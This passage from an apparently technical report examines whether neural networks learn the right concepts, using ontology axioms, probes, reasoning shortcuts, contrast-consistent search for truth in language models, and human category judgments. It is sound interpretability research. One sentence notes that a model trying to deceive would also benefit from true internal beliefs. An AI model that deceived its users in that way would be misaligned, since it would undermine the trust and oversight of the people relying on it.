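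2. **The concept has the wrong label.** Collect new examples of the labeled concept and check whether they activate the extracted one. Then ask people who don't know the label to describe the inputs that break the axiom. Some may be ambiguous to people too. When Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, scored handwritten 7s for being both a 1 and a 7, the highest scores went to 7s that looked like 1s.
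3. **The threshold is in the wrong place.** Set it on separate labeled data and see whether the violation survives small changes. The auditor shouldn't choose the threshold that gives the fewest violations, because one so high that the dolphin probe never fires would give none.
4. **The extraction failed.** Test the same axiom with another probe and another SAE, as in the elephant example.
5. **The model's concept differs from the human one.** Guess what the model might be detecting instead, then find or build inputs where the guess and the human concept disagree. The level with the permeable wall was a test of this kind.

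In the worked audit, the mammal probe did not fire on 50 of the 200 pictures on which the dolphin probe fired. Suppose the axiom is correct and people confirm that 46 of these 50 pictures show dolphins. With a better threshold, the mammal probe fires on 10 of the 46, and a second probe fires on another 6, which leaves 30 pictures to explain.

The auditor now looks for what these 30 pictures have in common. Suppose 120 of the original 200 pictures show the open sea and 80 show pools. If the setting made no difference, about 18 of the 30 would show the sea. If 29 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. So is a slightly misplaced threshold, which would probably have caused errors in both settings. The model may have learned a "mammal" concept that depends partly on the background.

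But the probes could cause this cluster, for example if their training pictures contained few mammals at sea. The auditor can retrain the probes with more such pictures, then edit the 29 sea pictures to show the same dolphins in a pool. If the retrained probe still fails on the sea pictures but fires on the pool versions, and the network's answer changes from "fish" to "mammal", the model is more likely the cause.

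Violations also suggest misgeneralization if they become more common when inputs differ systematically from the training data (distribution shift). In CoinRun, they would appear as soon as the coin moved. Probes can also become less accurate on new kinds of input, so the auditor should retrain them on labeled examples of those inputs. If a retrained probe finds the concept, the information was in the activations and the old probe failed to detect it. If it doesn't, and the model's answers are also wrong on these inputs, the model is the more likely cause.

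### Contextual bias in crop networks

Image networks commonly misgeneralize through contextual bias, relying on the background instead of the object. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, mention an extreme case from earlier research. A model given only eight background pixels from each image in PlantVillage, a collection of plant disease photographs, reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

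Their own study builds on an earlier experiment with four types of image network trained on whole pictures of crops, weeds and flowers. The researchers tested these networks on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the center and four corners of each picture. Most patches showed little or none of the plant, but on some datasets the networks still did much better than chance. Unequal class sizes explained only part of this effect.

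Dalal and colleagues investigated what the inner layers respond to in such patches. They used five of the datasets and examined three depths in each network (mid, mid-deep and deep). In each layer, they chose 50 neurons whose activations varied a lot and were correlated with the network's confidence.

They described each patch with standard measurements of properties such as edges, texture and shape. They divided each measurement's range into intervals and recorded each patch's intervals in an ontology. For each neuron, they then ran concept induction with the activation cutoffs from the 2023 study of a scene classifier, but left out patches that didn't activate the neuron at all. DL-Learner searched for an expression that separated strongly activating patches from weakly activating ones, such as "patches whose edge strength lies in a certain interval".

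They tested the expressions on the 30% of patches they had set aside. An expression passed if the patches it described activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others did, and if the difference was at least medium in size. By their measure, a medium difference means that a matching patch activates the neuron more strongly than a non-matching one in about two thirds of random pairs, ignoring ties. Of the 48,013 expressions, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. If none of the associations were real, chance would produce at most about 2,400 significant results.

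The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in mid layers to 26.9% in mid-deep layers and 12.0% in deep layers. Some of this drop may come from the choice of measurements. A language model chose which ones to test at each depth, and it chose edge measurements, which had the highest pass rate (64.5%), only for mid layers. But the pass rate also fell for one group of texture measurements tested at all three depths, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

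The pass rate didn't track how much the networks relied on context:

| Dataset | Accuracy on patches | Chance | Expressions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

The pass rates are hard to compare between datasets. In WeedCrop, with 2,822 pictures, all but one of the 1,642 significant results also met the effect-size requirement. In Cassava, with 21,397 pictures, only 2,164 of 6,046 did. With few pictures, only large differences are significant, so a dataset can have a low pass rate just because it is small.

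Even without this problem, the pass rate would be a poor measure of contextual bias. A neuron that detects edges will respond to edges in a corner patch whether or not the network uses the background to identify the plant. To test whether it does, one would have to remove or change the background and see whether the prediction changes. Dalal and colleagues suggest this test for future work. Their study shows what many neurons respond to in these patches, but the evidence that the networks rely on context comes from the earlier accuracy tests.

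The earlier tests are also closer to a constraint check. One could write the axiom PredictedWeed ⊑ ∃shows.Weed, meaning that every picture classified as a weed shows a weed. A patch of bare soil that the network classifies as a weed breaks this axiom, even if the patch came from a picture of a weed and the accuracy test counted the answer as correct.

### Images that narrowly fail a rule

In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) designed test images to separate an intended rule from simpler ones. They wrote ten rules about the objects in COCO photographs. "Double Serving", for example, requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. A photograph with only a cup, or with all three objects, narrowly fails this rule. A street scene with none of them fails it by a wide margin.

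To find the narrow failures systematically, the researchers listed every combination of objects that satisfies a rule, changed one element at a time, and collected photographs that matched the results. The full dataset has 25,000 training and 3,500 test images.

A model that answers "yes" whenever a photograph contains a bottle, a cup or a pizza gets every true case of "Double Serving" right, and every photograph with none of the three, but it gets all the near misses wrong. The results suggest that many models learned something like this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten rules.

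| Model | Balanced accuracy | Near misses | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained directly on the rules | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 |
| CLIP concepts + small neural network | 86.5 | 27.1 | 92.2 |
| Objects found by Mask R-CNN + small neural network | 92.1 | 48.5 | 92.9 |
| Correct object labels + linear classifier | 94.0 | 44.1 | 96.0 |
| Correct object labels + small neural network | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 |

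The model with CLIP concepts answered "yes" to about 73% of the near misses, although its balanced accuracy was 86.5%. The last two rows help explain why. Even with correct object labels, a linear classifier failed on most near misses, because a weighted sum can't express conditions like "exactly two". A small neural network can, and it solved nearly all of them. When Mask R-CNN supplied the object labels instead, the network's score fell by almost half. A model can therefore break a rule because its concepts are inaccurate or because it combines accurate concepts incorrectly.

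Steinmann and colleagues also gave language models that accept images 24 training examples per rule. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%. Claude stated one rule exactly, that an image must contain a traffic light and a bicycle, bus or train, but for "Double Serving" it described only a related pattern.

Near misses expose only the simpler rules their designers thought of. "Surf Trip" requires as many people as surfboards, with at least one of each. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model could use the presence of water as a shortcut, which their near misses wouldn't necessarily reveal because those examples vary only the listed objects.

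An auditor can use the same approach to choose test inputs. For Dolphin ⊑ Mammal, the most useful pictures would show dolphins with none of the features that mammals usually have in photographs, such as legs and fur. Pictures of sharks would help the auditor check whether the dolphin probe detects only body shape.

### What logical checks add to ordinary testing

One can detect the misgeneralization without logical constraints by counting how often the agent gets the coin in test levels that place it randomly. But this requires knowing the correct outcome for each input, whereas a constraint check needs no labels once its probes are trained.

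*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon et al., 2017) uses such violations to estimate how often classifiers are wrong. If two classifiers make predictions that can't both be true, at least one is wrong. Suppose a mammal classifier and a fish classifier both say "yes" to the same 8% of pictures of single animals. Their error rates must then add up to at least 8%, which we can work out without labeling any pictures. The full method also uses agreement between classifiers, and its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four datasets.

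Logical checks can also find errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote short programs that check a model's outputs, for instance that a car doesn't vanish from a video and reappear a moment later. They inspected 50 alarms from each of six checks, and between 88% and 100% of each check's alarms were real errors. In the video task, some errors involved detections around the 94th percentile of confidence, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would have missed them. The experiment didn't measure how many errors the checks missed.

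Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared rules with other detectors directly. The task was to recognize inputs unlike the training data, such as random noise or photographs of unrelated scenes. For traffic signs, they trained separate networks to predict the type, color and shape of a sign, and used rules such as that a stop sign is a red octagon. They tested strict rules, where any violation raises an alarm, and weighted rules, whose alarm score is

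D(x) = −Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

Here φᵢ(x) is 1 if input x satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is a weight learned from normal data. Breaking a rule raises the score by that rule's weight, so one can see which rule caused an alarm. The table gives the probability, in percent, that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a normal one.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Traffic signs, shared network | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
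| Strict rules | 86.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Weighted rules | 86.2 | 53.6 | 84.1 |
| Combined confidence of several networks | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.4 |
| Weighted rules and combined confidence | 99.9 | 98.9 | 90.4 |

On traffic signs, the rules did much worse than confidence, and combining the two barely improved on confidence alone. On faces, weighted rules helped, but adding strict rules to the confidence score lowered its performance from 83.4 to 54.5. A detector that measures how far an input's activations are from typical ones reached 95.1 on faces without rules and 96.0 with weighted rules.

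The column for the shared network matters most for an audit. In that column, type, color and shape were all read from the activations of a single network, as an auditor's concepts would be, and the rules did about as well as guessing. This is probably because the predictions tend to be wrong at the same time. If the network classifies a patch of noise as a stop sign, it may also classify it as red and octagonal, which breaks no rule. A low violation count from a single network is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are accurate.

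These experiments tested how well methods detect unfamiliar inputs, which is a different problem from detecting misgeneralization. A model that has learned the wrong rule may not be uncertain, since the input can be entirely normal under that rule. A fairer comparison would use cases like the displaced coin and measure how many errors each method finds with the same number of false alarms.

An evaluation should also test whether violations add information beyond the network's confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar test of a different check, which measures whether a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. That check detected errors less well than confidence did on all four datasets, and it mostly reflected the same information. Logical violations could also add little if they occur mainly on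 inputs where the network is already unsure.

A logical check finds only errors that break a stated axiom. If a network mistakes every dolphin for a seal, it breaks no axiom about mammals and fish, because both are mammals. Some researchers therefore learn additional rules from a classifier's mistakes. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) gives the example of a car classifier that outputs both "japan" and "us" for the same car, and *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) describes how to recover such constraints when nobody has written them down. But learning which patterns signal an error requires examples whose errors are already known, so this approach loses some of the advantage of working without labels.

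## If every constraint holds, does the model have the right concepts?

Suppose an audit finds no violations. The dolphin probe fires only where the mammal probe does, and the mammal and fish probes never fire together. The network may still not have learned what dolphins, mammals and fish are, because axioms only restrict how extensions relate to each other, and many wrong extensions relate to each other in the right way.

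### Passing by staying silent

A probe that never activates, like the dolphin feature, satisfies every subclass axiom in which it is the narrower concept and every disjointness axiom that mentions it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If none of a network's probes ever activate, the network satisfies any ontology that contains only subclass and disjointness axioms.

Networks can learn to pass in this way. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits but replaced the labels on all the 6s with a rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. They compared several methods of training a network to obey such a rule. The table shows how some of the networks classified new pictures of 6s.

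| Training method | Upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | Upright 6 classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

A network breaks the rule only if it classifies the upside-down picture as a 9 and the upright one as something other than a 6. The Semantic Loss network never broke it on these pictures, because it never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9. But it also never recognized a 6. The DeepStochLog network recognized nearly all of them, but may have broken the rule on up to 2.3% of the pictures. An audit that only counted violations could therefore rank the Semantic Loss network higher. Checking how often the "if" part was true reveals the difference, since it was true 0% of the time for Semantic Loss and 65% for DeepStochLog.

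### Interchangeable siblings

Probes that fire on many pictures can also satisfy every constraint and still have the wrong names. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small example in which dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. Suppose that mammals, birds and fish are also disjoint. If we swap the names "Dog" and "Cat", every axiom still holds, because the same axioms apply to both. We can also swap "Duck" and "Shark", as long as we swap "Bird" and "Fish" too. Of the seven concepts, only "Mammal" can be identified from its position, because only it has two concepts below it.

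In general, k interchangeable siblings allow k! labelings. Four dog breeds allow 24, and ten allow 3,628,800.

The axioms also don't fully determine the boundaries of concepts. In this ontology, the mammal probe must fire on the dogs and cats and not on the birds and fish, but it can either fire or not fire on lizards. If the test collection includes 20 pictures of lizards, the probe can fire on any subset of them, so about a million different extensions (2²⁰) pass the audit.

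An auditor who trains a cat probe on labeled pictures of cats is unlikely to end up with a dog probe, but that is because of the labels, not the axioms. Swapped names are a bigger risk when researchers name SAE features by their position in a hierarchy, or when a network learns its concepts from rules.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys what goes wrong when networks learn concepts from rules. In these systems, a neural network predicts concepts from the input, and logical rules connect those concepts to an answer. Developers usually train the system on correct answers without labeling the concepts. A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when the system uses the wrong concepts but still gives accurate answers that comply with the rules.

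One of their examples is a car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops every time it should. More data wouldn't fix this, even if the training set contained every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the network already gives the right answer for all of them.

The confusion matters once someone uses the same concepts with different rules. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, so one using this network would then drive on even with pedestrians in the road. Marconato and colleagues also warn that wrong concepts undermine formal verification. A proof that a car always stops for pedestrians doesn't guarantee that it will if the network's "pedestrian" concept detects red lights.

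An auditor usually examines a network trained without such rules, so the rules can't have caused a shortcut. The auditor still needs to know how many different interpretations of the concepts would satisfy the same constraints.

### Four outputs and eight readings

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show how to count these readings. In their example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which are supposed to stand for the digits 0 to 3 in that order. Each output must stand for a different digit, and there are two constraints:

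- the digits for n₀ and n₃ add up to 3
- the digits for n₁ and n₂ add up to 3

The first output, n₀, can stand for any of the four digits, which determines n₃. Then n₁ can stand for either of the two remaining digits, which determines n₂. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible assignments satisfy the constraints. Written in the order n₀n₁n₂n₃, they are 0123 (the intended one), 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210.

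Swapping two concepts at a time and checking whether a constraint breaks can miss this kind of ambiguity. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints *discriminative* if no such swap turns one valid assignment into another. They prove that constraints with a unique solution must be discriminative, but discriminative constraints can still have several solutions. In their counterexample, there are three outputs, and each must be one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. The assignments 012, 120 and 201 are all valid. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but rotating all three doesn't. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. Exchanging the names "rock" and "paper" changes the rules, but renaming rock to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock doesn't.

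Deciding whether the intended assignment is the only valid one is coNP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed alternative, and one valid alternative proves that the constraints are ambiguous, but no known algorithm can always rule out alternatives in polynomial time. A search on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs took about half a second or less per task. When each output had to stand for a different concept, two of the tasks had no alternatives left, but two driving tasks still had at least 10,000. The search used only a few sample cases for the driving tasks, so the full tasks may allow fewer alternatives.

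An auditor could run a similar search on the reference ontology before examining the network. If another way of assigning the names satisfies the same axioms, passing the check can't show which assignment is right.

Labeled cases can remove the ambiguity. In the example with four outputs, learning that n₀ stands for 0 leaves only the assignments 0123 and 0213, and learning that n₁ stands for 1 then leaves only 0123. Asking about n₃ second would be a waste, because the first label already determines what it stands for. With r concepts and k alternatives to the intended assignment, identifying the intended one takes at least logᵣ(k + 1) labels, rounded up. In this example, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed.

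Some tasks need far more. In one driving task, the researchers' greedy repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs. It failed on two other tasks, which is odd because fixing every output leaves only one assignment by definition.

### Using a constraint to look for truth

Researchers have also used logical constraints to find concepts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training a probe to find what a language model represents as true without telling the probe which statements are true. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

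They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run both versions through the model and record the activations. Then they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

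[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5, which would also make the first term zero. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

Averaged over five older language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

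The constraint can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because exchanging the two probabilities leaves the loss the same if they add up to 1. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. They note that conjunctions could settle the question in principle. "True" and "false" are interchangeable under negation, like the cat and dog above, but not under conjunction, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are true and false if either part is false.

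### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have it. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a 1 and the "No" version a 0 if the question is longer than ten words, and do the reverse if it isn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe only measures length.

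The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training would find it. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and ran them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS was supposed to learn whether the reviews were positive. Its accuracy at this fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly.

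In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the cases those views affected. Alice's opinions are also consistent, since she doesn't think the same review is both positive and negative, so the constraint can't rule them out.

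The constraint may have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, made predictions similar to CCS's without using the consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature can be the truth, which would explain why CCS worked on the original prompts.

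### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for something inside a language model to count as a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It gives correct results on questions to which the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It obeys the laws of logic or probability, extends to combinations such as "A and B", and doesn't depend on how a sentence is phrased.
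- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, for example for both cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model uses it to determine what to output.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a probe that is accurate on the sentences tested can still fail on others. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes on negated statements, and accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. CCS was also unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations. CCS learns from pairs that differ in the answer, "Yes" or "No", which evidently doesn't guarantee consistency when the sentence itself contains "not".

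Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak a test, because too many properties other than truth pass it. Their examples include "true and easy to verify", "believed by most Westerners" and "true at world w", where w can be any possible world. The last is the hardest to exclude. Every law of logic holds in a complete and consistent story where dolphins are fish, so a probe that tracked truth in that story would be perfectly coherent.

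These standards are for beliefs, but they apply fairly well to concepts. An ontology audit mainly tests coherence. To meet the other standards, a dolphin probe would have to classify labeled pictures correctly, work on drawings as well as photographs, and detect something the network uses.

### What richer axioms can exclude

Passing is stronger evidence if the axioms are harder to satisfy. For example, a probe for majority opinion can pass a test of negation and fail a test of conjunction. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B".

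*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes extending CCS to many related statements at once. It measures incoherence as the distance from the probe's probabilities to the nearest set that obeys all the constraints. If a probe gives "this is a dolphin" a probability of 0.7 and "this is a mammal" 0.5, the nearest coherent values are both 0.6. With squared distance, the incoherence is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For a statement and its negation, twice the squared distance equals the first term of the CCS loss.

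Takemura and Inoue tested the effect of adding rules. They trained networks on pairs of pictures of digits from 0 to 4, giving only the sums, and started with four: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network could satisfy these by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by reading them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, and it raised the accuracy of one system, NeurASP, from 41.1% to 97.4%. Another system, Logic Tensor Networks, stayed at 19.1% even after two more rules, which is about what it would score by calling every picture the same digit. Rules that allow only one reading don't guarantee that training finds it, but they are more useful to an auditor, because a network that consistently misreads one digit as another would break a rule.

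The auditor could likewise separate cats from dogs by adding the axiom that cats have retractable claws and dogs don't. But this requires a probe for retractable claws, which could also have the wrong label. If someone swaps "retractable" with "non-retractable" as well as "cat" with "dog", all the axioms hold again.

Adding more axioms about concepts can't solve this completely. If every row in the table of which probes fire on which pictures is moved down by one, each picture gets the results of the picture before it. Most of the results may now be wrong, but every count stays the same. The dolphin and mammal probes still fire together as often as they did before, and so do the mammal and fish probes. Every subsumption and disjointness axiom therefore holds to the same degree. Axioms with roles wouldn't help either if the relations were shifted in the same way. To notice the shift, the auditor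 has to know what at least some of the pictures show.

### What labeled examples can exclude

A few labeled examples can greatly improve the concepts a network learns. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give their network a few labeled examples of each concept and average the internal vectors for those examples into one reference point, or *prototype*. The network then classifies a new input by its distance from the prototypes, while training also rewards it for obeying the rules. With one labeled example per concept, they raised the concept F1 score of DeepProbLog, another rule-based system, from 4% to 96% on a handwritten-digit task and from 25% to 94% on a geometric-shape task.

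This works well when the alternatives differ on nearly every input. For example, one labeled cat is enough to tell whether the names "Cat" and "Dog" are swapped. The calculation with two labels and eight readings also assumes that each output already corresponds to exactly one digit, so that a single label fixes the meaning of the whole group. A probe that fires on most cats and a few foxes doesn't fit that assumption. The auditor needs labeled pictures of foxes to discover that it fires on some of them, and labeled pictures of lizards to check whether the mammal probe fires on lizards.

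Another limit is that people can only label cases they are sure about, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. On settled facts, "true" and "accepted by scientists" give the same labels. They differ mainly on open questions, where nobody can supply a reliable label.

### What causal tests can exclude

A causal test, such as the interchange interventions described earlier, can rule out readings that fit the data but play no part in the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who changed a model's activations along a candidate truth direction and checked whether its judgments of true and false statements changed. Such a test could expose a probe that had learned to detect "Banana" if editing the probe's direction had no effect on the model's judgment of the review.

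Showing that a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar, where it is clear which verb form an edit should produce. A belief's effect on the output depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both a model that is trying to tell the truth and one that is trying to deceive, and the two will produce different outputs.

A wrong concept can also pass a causal test. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights does use its "red light" concept. If the auditor switches that concept off when a pedestrian is in the road, the car drives on, just as a car with the correct concept would if the auditor switched it off at a red light. A labeled picture of a pedestrian would reveal the confusion.

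Some wrong readings could pass all three kinds of test. Suppose the mammal probe fires on lizards, the network uses what the probe detects, and neither the axioms nor the labeled pictures include lizards. Then the network's concept may be closer to "mammal or lizard". Like the agent that ran past the coin, the network will behave correctly until someone tests it on a lizard.

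## Can crisp logic be applied to graded concepts?

So far, this report has used the reference ontology to describe how people's concepts relate. But people break simple axioms too, and many human concepts have no sharp boundary.

### Chairs, car seats and furniture

Subsumption is transitive. If every car seat is a chair and every chair is furniture, then every car seat is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people's judgments follow this rule. Twenty students judged whether chairs, beds, lamps, shelves and cases are furniture. They also judged whether each of 80 objects belongs to one of these kinds and whether it is furniture. All 20 agreed that chairs are furniture, but 10 called a car seat a chair and denied that it is furniture, and 13 did the same for a ski resort's chair lift.

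A second experiment covered seven other categories, such as tools and sports, and two new kinds of furniture, clocks and mirrors. Fifteen of its 22 students consistently counted clocks as furniture, and 14 of them judged that Big Ben is a clock but not furniture. When students accepted the general statement, their judgments broke transitivity 22% of the time in the first experiment and 21% in the second. These figures don't show how common such judgments are, because Hampton picked the objects to produce them about a quarter of the time.

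The students mostly broke transitivity on the same objects, so careless answers can't explain the result. At the end of the second experiment, when they had just gone through the counterexamples, they judged the general statements again and were as confident as before that clocks are furniture.

Some cases may come from words with two meanings. A car headlight might be a "lamp" only in a sense that has nothing to do with furniture. If so, students who stuck to one sense should have said it was neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton looked at 44 objects that divided the students. Among the answers that didn't break transitivity, 230 were rejections on both counts and 232 were acceptances on both. Double meanings can therefore explain at most about half of these objects.

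Hampton's explanation is that people take "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture, and that most would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. On this reading, the students didn't contradict themselves. They may have judged by resemblance, which doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and stand in homes, while car seats resemble chairs because they have a back and people sit on them.

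People also disagree about where a category ends. In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), 30 students went through 540 item-category pairs twice, judging whether each item belonged to the category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers aren't. On items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. An auditor therefore can't compare the set of things a model counts as furniture with a settled human one.

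### Has a model that agrees with people failed?

Suppose a language model answers as Hampton's students did, and the reference ontology contains Chair ⊑ Furniture and CarSeat ⊑ Chair. The reasoner will report a contradiction when the model denies that car seats are furniture.

One answer is that the model has failed. People build ontologies so that programs can draw conclusions from them, and a program that relies on this model's general statements will draw a false one. A shop that used those statements to sort its catalog would list child car seats under furniture, where customers would have trouble finding them even if they make the same judgments as the model.

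The other answer is that the model has learned the concept correctly and the axiom is wrong. Before blaming a model, an auditor should test Chair ⊑ Furniture on human labels, and would find that they violate it too. To satisfy both axioms, the model would have to classify car seats as furniture, and at least half of the students would disagree with that.

Both answers are reasonable because they concern different uses. To check whether a reasoner can safely use the model's concepts, an auditor should count the violation. To check whether the model has learned what people mean, the auditor should compare its exceptions with people's, object by object. A model that excludes car seats and chair lifts from furniture has human-like exceptions, but one that excludes kitchen chairs fails both checks. As with "all mammals", it also helps to ask the model whether all chairs are furniture, because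 if it answers no, its exceptions don't contradict that answer.

### Brown apples

Combining graded concepts also causes trouble. In description logic, anything in A ⊓ B is also in A. The natural graded version is that nothing can belong to A ⊓ B to a higher degree than it belongs to A.

The usual fuzzy-logic rule says that something belongs to a combined concept to the lower of the degrees to which it belongs to the two parts. In 1981, Osherson and Smith argued that this fails if concepts are prototypes, that is, if people judge membership by similarity to a typical example. For instance, a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested such cases with 48 pictures. One group of 20 people rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective such as "brown", another group rated it for a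 noun such as "apple", and a third for the combination. When the adjective was unusual for the noun, as with a picture of a brown apple, the ratings on a ten-point scale averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The minimum rule predicts 3.54 for the combination. Multiplying the two degrees would give an even lower value, and averaging them would give about 5.2.

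Kamp and Partee (1995) replied in *Prototype theory and compositionality* that many of the problems come from fuzzy logic and disappear in *supervaluation theory*. In this theory, a statement about a borderline case is true if it is true wherever one might reasonably draw the boundary. Take a fruit that is an apple to degree 0.5. With the minimum rule, "it is an apple and not an apple" is also true to degree 0.5, which is absurd. In supervaluation theory the statement is false, because any sharp boundary puts the fruit on one side or the other.

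Supervaluation theory can also produce degrees. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives the example of a man who is 172 cm tall. If the boundary for "tall" could lie anywhere from 170 to 180 cm, he counts as tall for a fifth of the possible boundaries, so he is tall to degree 0.2. But this doesn't solve the problem with combinations. Any boundaries that make something a brown apple also make it an apple, so it can't be a brown apple to a higher degree than it is an apple.

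Kamp and Partee therefore distinguish membership from typicality. A brown apple is fully an apple, though a poor example of one. Hampton accepts that the two measures differ but argues that both depend on similarity to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership rises from 0 to 1 over the borderline region and then stays at 1. Robins and penguins are both fully birds, although robins are more typical. This model fits people's judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. Hampton also asks what, other than similarity to typical fruit, could make a tomato more of a fruit than a pumpkin.

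The dispute matters for an audit because the strength of a probe or SAE feature may measure typicality rather than membership. A "brown apple" feature could then respond more strongly to a brown apple than the "apple" feature does. An auditor who compared the two strengths directly would report a violation even though the model had no fault. The conjunction rule applies to membership, so the auditor should first apply a threshold to each feature, low enough that atypical apples still count as apples.

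Supervaluation theory also gives a reason to check whether a violation persists under small changes in the threshold. If a picture violates the disjointness axiom at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, and both thresholds are reasonable, the violation is only borderline.

### Chaining statements that are 90% true

Auditors also use thresholds for axioms, for example when they accept A ⊑ B because 90% of the As are Bs. Chaining axioms accepted this way is unsafe.

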